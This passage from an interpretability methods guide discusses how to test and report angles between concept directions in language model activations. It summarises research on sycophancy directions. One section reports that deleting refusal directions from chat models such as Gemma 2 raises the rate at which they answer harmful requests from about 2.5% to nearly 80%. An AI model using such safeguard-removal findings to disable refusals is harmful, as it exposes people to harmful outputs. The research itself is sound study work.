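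Another version of the control keeps the trained token embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. In Pythia-160m, the embeddings of place names alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did significantly better. When applied to angles, this control distinguishes overlap created by the trained layers from overlap already in the embeddings. M has to come from the randomised model too, because its activations have a different covariance.

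A matched-spectrum metric tests whether the particular directions that M emphasises matter. It keeps M's eigenvalues but replaces the eigenvectors with random ones, as Acharya and colleagues did in their transfer test. Such metrics average out to a multiple of the dot product, so a pair with a Euclidean cosine of c gets cosines scattered around c, with a standard deviation of about (1 − c²) divided by the square root of the effective dimension. If the cosine under the real M falls within that scatter, we have learned nothing about this pair from M's eigenvectors that we couldn't learn from the dot product.

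Any of these controls gives a p-value. *The Dead Salmons* counts the random draws that score at least as high as the real result, adds 1, and divides by the number of draws plus 1. With 20 draws, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, which is just below 0.05. Testing ten pairs of concepts with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which requires at least 199 draws. To test whether two subspaces are further apart than expected by chance, we count the draws that have no more overlap than the real pair.

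Other concepts extracted in the same way are a stricter baseline than random directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035, about ten times the typical value for random directions in that model. Its cosine with empathy versus indifference was 0.943. A cosine of 0.16 would easily pass a test against random directions, but it is typical for a pair of concepts in this collection.

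### A ceiling for a claim of separation

Before concluding that two concepts are distinct, we need to compare the angle between them with the angle between split-half estimates of the same concept. The halves should differ in any respect that should not affect the conclusion, such as topic, wording or speaker.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimated each emotion's direction in a speech model twice, using different speakers each time. The two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 (49 degrees), while "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60 (53 degrees). "Happy" was similarly close to "surprise", but "sad" was clearly separate from every other emotion. The margin between an emotion's similarity to itself and its similarity to other emotions distinguished the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't. When the directions came from the same speakers,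 about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was similarity between voices, so shared examples can inflate overlap even when the labels are correct.

*From Stories to Features* likewise compares each concept's self-agreement with its cosine to the nearest other concept, measuring both across separate halves of the data. Self-agreement can be low because there are too few examples, a particular risk after whitening, or because no single direction describes the concept well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the mean cosine between the individual activation differences and their average, which helps distinguish these two causes. If self-agreement improves with more examples while the individual differences still point in very different directions, the average is reliable but describes few of the examples.

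### Testing an angle against behaviour

The direct test for readouts is to measure transfer in both directions. Ying and colleagues found that angles under Σ predicted transfer well for truthfulness probes. The Euclidean cosine was better at ranking those probes than at predicting their exact scores. Its squared rank correlation with transfer was 0.75, compared with 0.95 under Σ. Euclidean angles may therefore be useful for ranking concept pairs even where their exact values aren't.

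A cosine that predicts detection may not predict the effect of an intervention. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared the directions its method learned with mean-difference directions. Higher cosines usually went with better detection, but for directions built from activation gradients, the cosine had almost no relation to how well interventions worked.

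To test whether steering one concept disturbs another, we have to intervene on the first and measure both. Adding a vector to the activations requires no inner product, but deleting a direction v does. The usual formula, h − v(v'h)/(v'v), removes the Euclidean projection. Under the inner product x'My, the projection to remove is v(v'Mh)/(v'Mv), which leaves a different activation. Addition is therefore a more neutral test of competing inner products.

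### Orthogonal refusal directions that interact

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether orthogonal directions are independent. They used gradient descent to search for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 chat models. Deleting such a direction should make the model answer harmful requests but barely change its answers to harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. The method worked about as well as the usual difference between class means. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 2.5% to 78.6% after deleting the mean-difference direction and to 79.9% after deleting the optimised one.

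Wollschläger and colleagues then required the new direction to be orthogonal to the class-mean direction. Deleting one of two orthogonal directions from an activation can't change that activation's dot product with the other. Any change must come from later layers, which compute their outputs from the altered activation. They deleted one direction at every layer and measured the cosine between the other direction and the last token's activation on 128 harmful prompts. In the later layers, deleting either direction weakened the other. Two more models showed similar interactions.

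Both directions control refusal, so some interaction is unsurprising. If earlier layers stop computing a refusal, anything later layers derive from that computation will weaken too. The experiment shows that a right angle doesn't guarantee independence, but it provides little evidence about how often orthogonal directions for unrelated concepts interact.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer considered. They penalised such changes during the search and found several more directions that approximately met the criterion and still controlled refusal, although each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose steadily as they deleted more of these directions together, and once they deleted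 four it exceeded the rate from deleting the class-mean direction. Deleting class-mean directions from several layers together did not produce a similar increase.

The criterion still depends on the dot product, since it uses the same vector to shift an activation and to measure the direction's expression in it. The attack success rates don't have this problem, so the gain from deleting several directions together is better evidence that they work through different mechanisms. A direction's expression could also be measured with a probe trained for that purpose.

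The same study found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested. The basis vectors of each cone are orthogonal under the dot product, yet they have the same main effect on behaviour. Moving along any of them, or along any combination with positive weights, affects refusal, though less reliably in the larger cones.

### Separate directions for kinds of sycophancy

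*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which Euclidean angles and steering agree. The paper compares agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. For each behaviour, it takes the leading direction of the class-mean differences from nine datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 at layer 25, then moved somewhat closer again. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2.

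Steering towards false agreement raised false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers and changed other behaviours by at most 1.0 point. Praise steering in Llama-3.1-8B had a larger side effect, changing praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9 points.

The main experiment is weaker evidence for separate kinds of agreement than these figures suggest. The researchers steered forwards along the false-agreement direction and backwards along the true-agreement direction. The results would look equally selective if the model had just one direction for agreeing with any claim. Steering forwards would raise agreement mainly with false claims, because the model already agreed with nearly all true ones before steering, and steering backwards would lower agreement mainly with true claims, because it already agreed with almost no false ones.

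A harder set of 2,451 questions left more room for side effects, because the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. On these questions, steering changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the most affected other behaviour, and the corresponding ratio for true agreement was 2.9. These results support separate directions better than the main experiment did, although they show less separation. A test of side effects should start from rates that can move both up and down.

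*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a different geometry for sycophancy, in which the modes share a dominant direction and differ only in components with less variance. The study subtracted the same kind of baseline activation from every mode, so anything the modes share remains in all of the differences. Adding the directions to neutral activations produced sycophancy, but deleting them from sycophantic activations changed the behaviour by less than 7%, because the model represents sycophancy redundantly. If deleting a direction hardly affects its own concept, a lack of side effects on another concept is no evidence that the two are independent.

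### How Euclidean angles mislead

The errors go in both directions, so no single correction to a Euclidean angle can fix them all.

| Cause | Euclidean angle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two displacements share a dominant dimension | Too small | 25.8° in the five-dimensional example, 85.3° under Σ⁻¹ |
| A high-variance component in one displacement hides a direction they share | Too large | 71.6° for two lines, 16.7° under Σ⁻¹ |
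| Two readouts cancel the same distractor | Too small | 60° for the heartbeat sensors, 90° under Σ |
| Readouts differ where the data hardly vary | Too large | Truth probes that transfer well but have cosines near zero |
| Later layers turn different displacements into the same effect | Too large | Orthogonal refusal directions |
| A displacement contains components that hardly affect the output | Usually too large | Steering vectors with random additions |

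The last row describes an experiment in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) that added random orthogonal directions to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model. With ten random directions per vector, the average change in behaviour was between 0.06 and 0.16 standard deviations. If the vector and the addition have the same length, their sum is 45 degrees from the original vector, and two such sums with different additions are typically 60 degrees apart. Steering vectors 60 degrees apart can therefore have nearly the same effect on behaviour, and G gives little weight to the additions that separate them.

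Overlap can also be real and rarely matter. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two sparse autoencoder features as

cosine × share of inputs on which both are active × average product of their strengths on those inputs.

Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that are active together on 0.1% of inputs interfere one-twentieth as much as two with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together on 20%, if the activation strengths are similar. This measure describes how features combine in the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, so it doesn't replace a test of the model's output.

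### When the dot product is enough

The dot product is adequate for questions about the residual stream itself, such as whether two components write to the same subspace. It is also adequate when the metric suited to the question has a condition number close to 1 on the combined span of the two subspaces.

If a network reads each concept with the same vector that represents it, the angle between two concepts' vectors determines how much changing one concept affects the reading of the other. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) makes this assumption in a theorem about sparse autoencoder features. If f₁ and f₂ are two features of length 1, increasing the first by δ changes the reading of the second by δf₂'f₁, which is δ times their cosine. The theorem uses the squared cosines to bound the unintended change in the output. If the network instead reads the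 second feature with another vector w₂, the change is δw₂'f₁, which the angle between f₁ and f₂ doesn't determine.

One study trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features, placed it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. It then swapped the features that represent first names in mathematics problems. A stronger penalty made the swaps more isolated without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary problems. Because fine-tuning let the rest of the model adapt to the autoencoder, the result is better evidence for making features orthogonal than for reading Euclidean angles in an unmodified model.

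*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) also uses Euclidean principal angles between groups of features, where the smallest angle determines the worst-case interference. Some behavioural evidence suggests that such angles are informative. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used the cosines between the concepts in a command to predict errors on SCAN, a test of whether models can combine simple instructions. The largest, average and smallest cosines in a command each predicted errors in many settings. If a researcher has confirmed that Euclidean angles predict the behaviour of interest on some concept pairs, they have good reason to use them on similar pairs.

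### When two metrics disagree

Suppose the angle between two subspaces is 85 degrees under the dot product and 70 degrees under Σ. Before interpreting the difference, we should compare each angle with its own chance level and ceiling. If the effective dimension under Σ is 20, 70 degrees is close to chance for a pair of random lines, whereas 85 degrees under the dot product may reflect much more overlap than chance. The larger angle can therefore be stronger evidence of overlap.

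If a difference remains, the next step is to find the direction responsible. Let the columns of Q be a basis of the combined span of the two subspaces, and solve

Q'M₁Qx = λQ'M₂Qx.

The solutions with the largest and smallest λ give the directions Qx whose lengths differ most between the two metrics. In the five-dimensional example, with M₁ = Σ and M₂ = I, the largest λ is 94.8 and its direction is (6, 1, 1, 0, 0), which lies mostly along the high-variance coordinate. In a real model, a researcher can look at the texts with the highest and lowest activations along such a direction, then test its effect on the output, as with a dominant coordinate.

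The two angles can also both be correct. Two concepts might have clearly separate displacements under Σ_W⁻¹ but the same effect on the next token under G. A probe could then tell them apart, even though steering along either would change the next token in the same way. Researchers should report the conclusion that answers their original question, so they should choose the main metric before computing any angles.

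### What to report

A study that reports angles between concept subspaces should give:

1. The question, the metric chosen to answer it, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the angles.
2. The model, layer and token position, the kind of vector, how they extracted it, and how they chose each subspace's dimension.
3. The data behind M, including the number of examples, whether they subtracted the overall mean or the class means, and the angles at several levels of regularisation.
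4. Every principal angle under the chosen metric and under the dot product, with the condition number of M on the combined span.
5. The effective dimension of M, and the distribution of angles under each control, with the number of draws and any correction for multiple comparisons.
6. The angle between independent estimates of each concept, and an interval for the main result from resampling the examples.
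7. The result of a transfer test or an intervention, with the starting rate of each behaviour, the strength of the intervention, and its effects on both concepts.
8. The scope of the claim: whether it concerns the geometry of the activations, the detection of a concept, or the effects of changing one.
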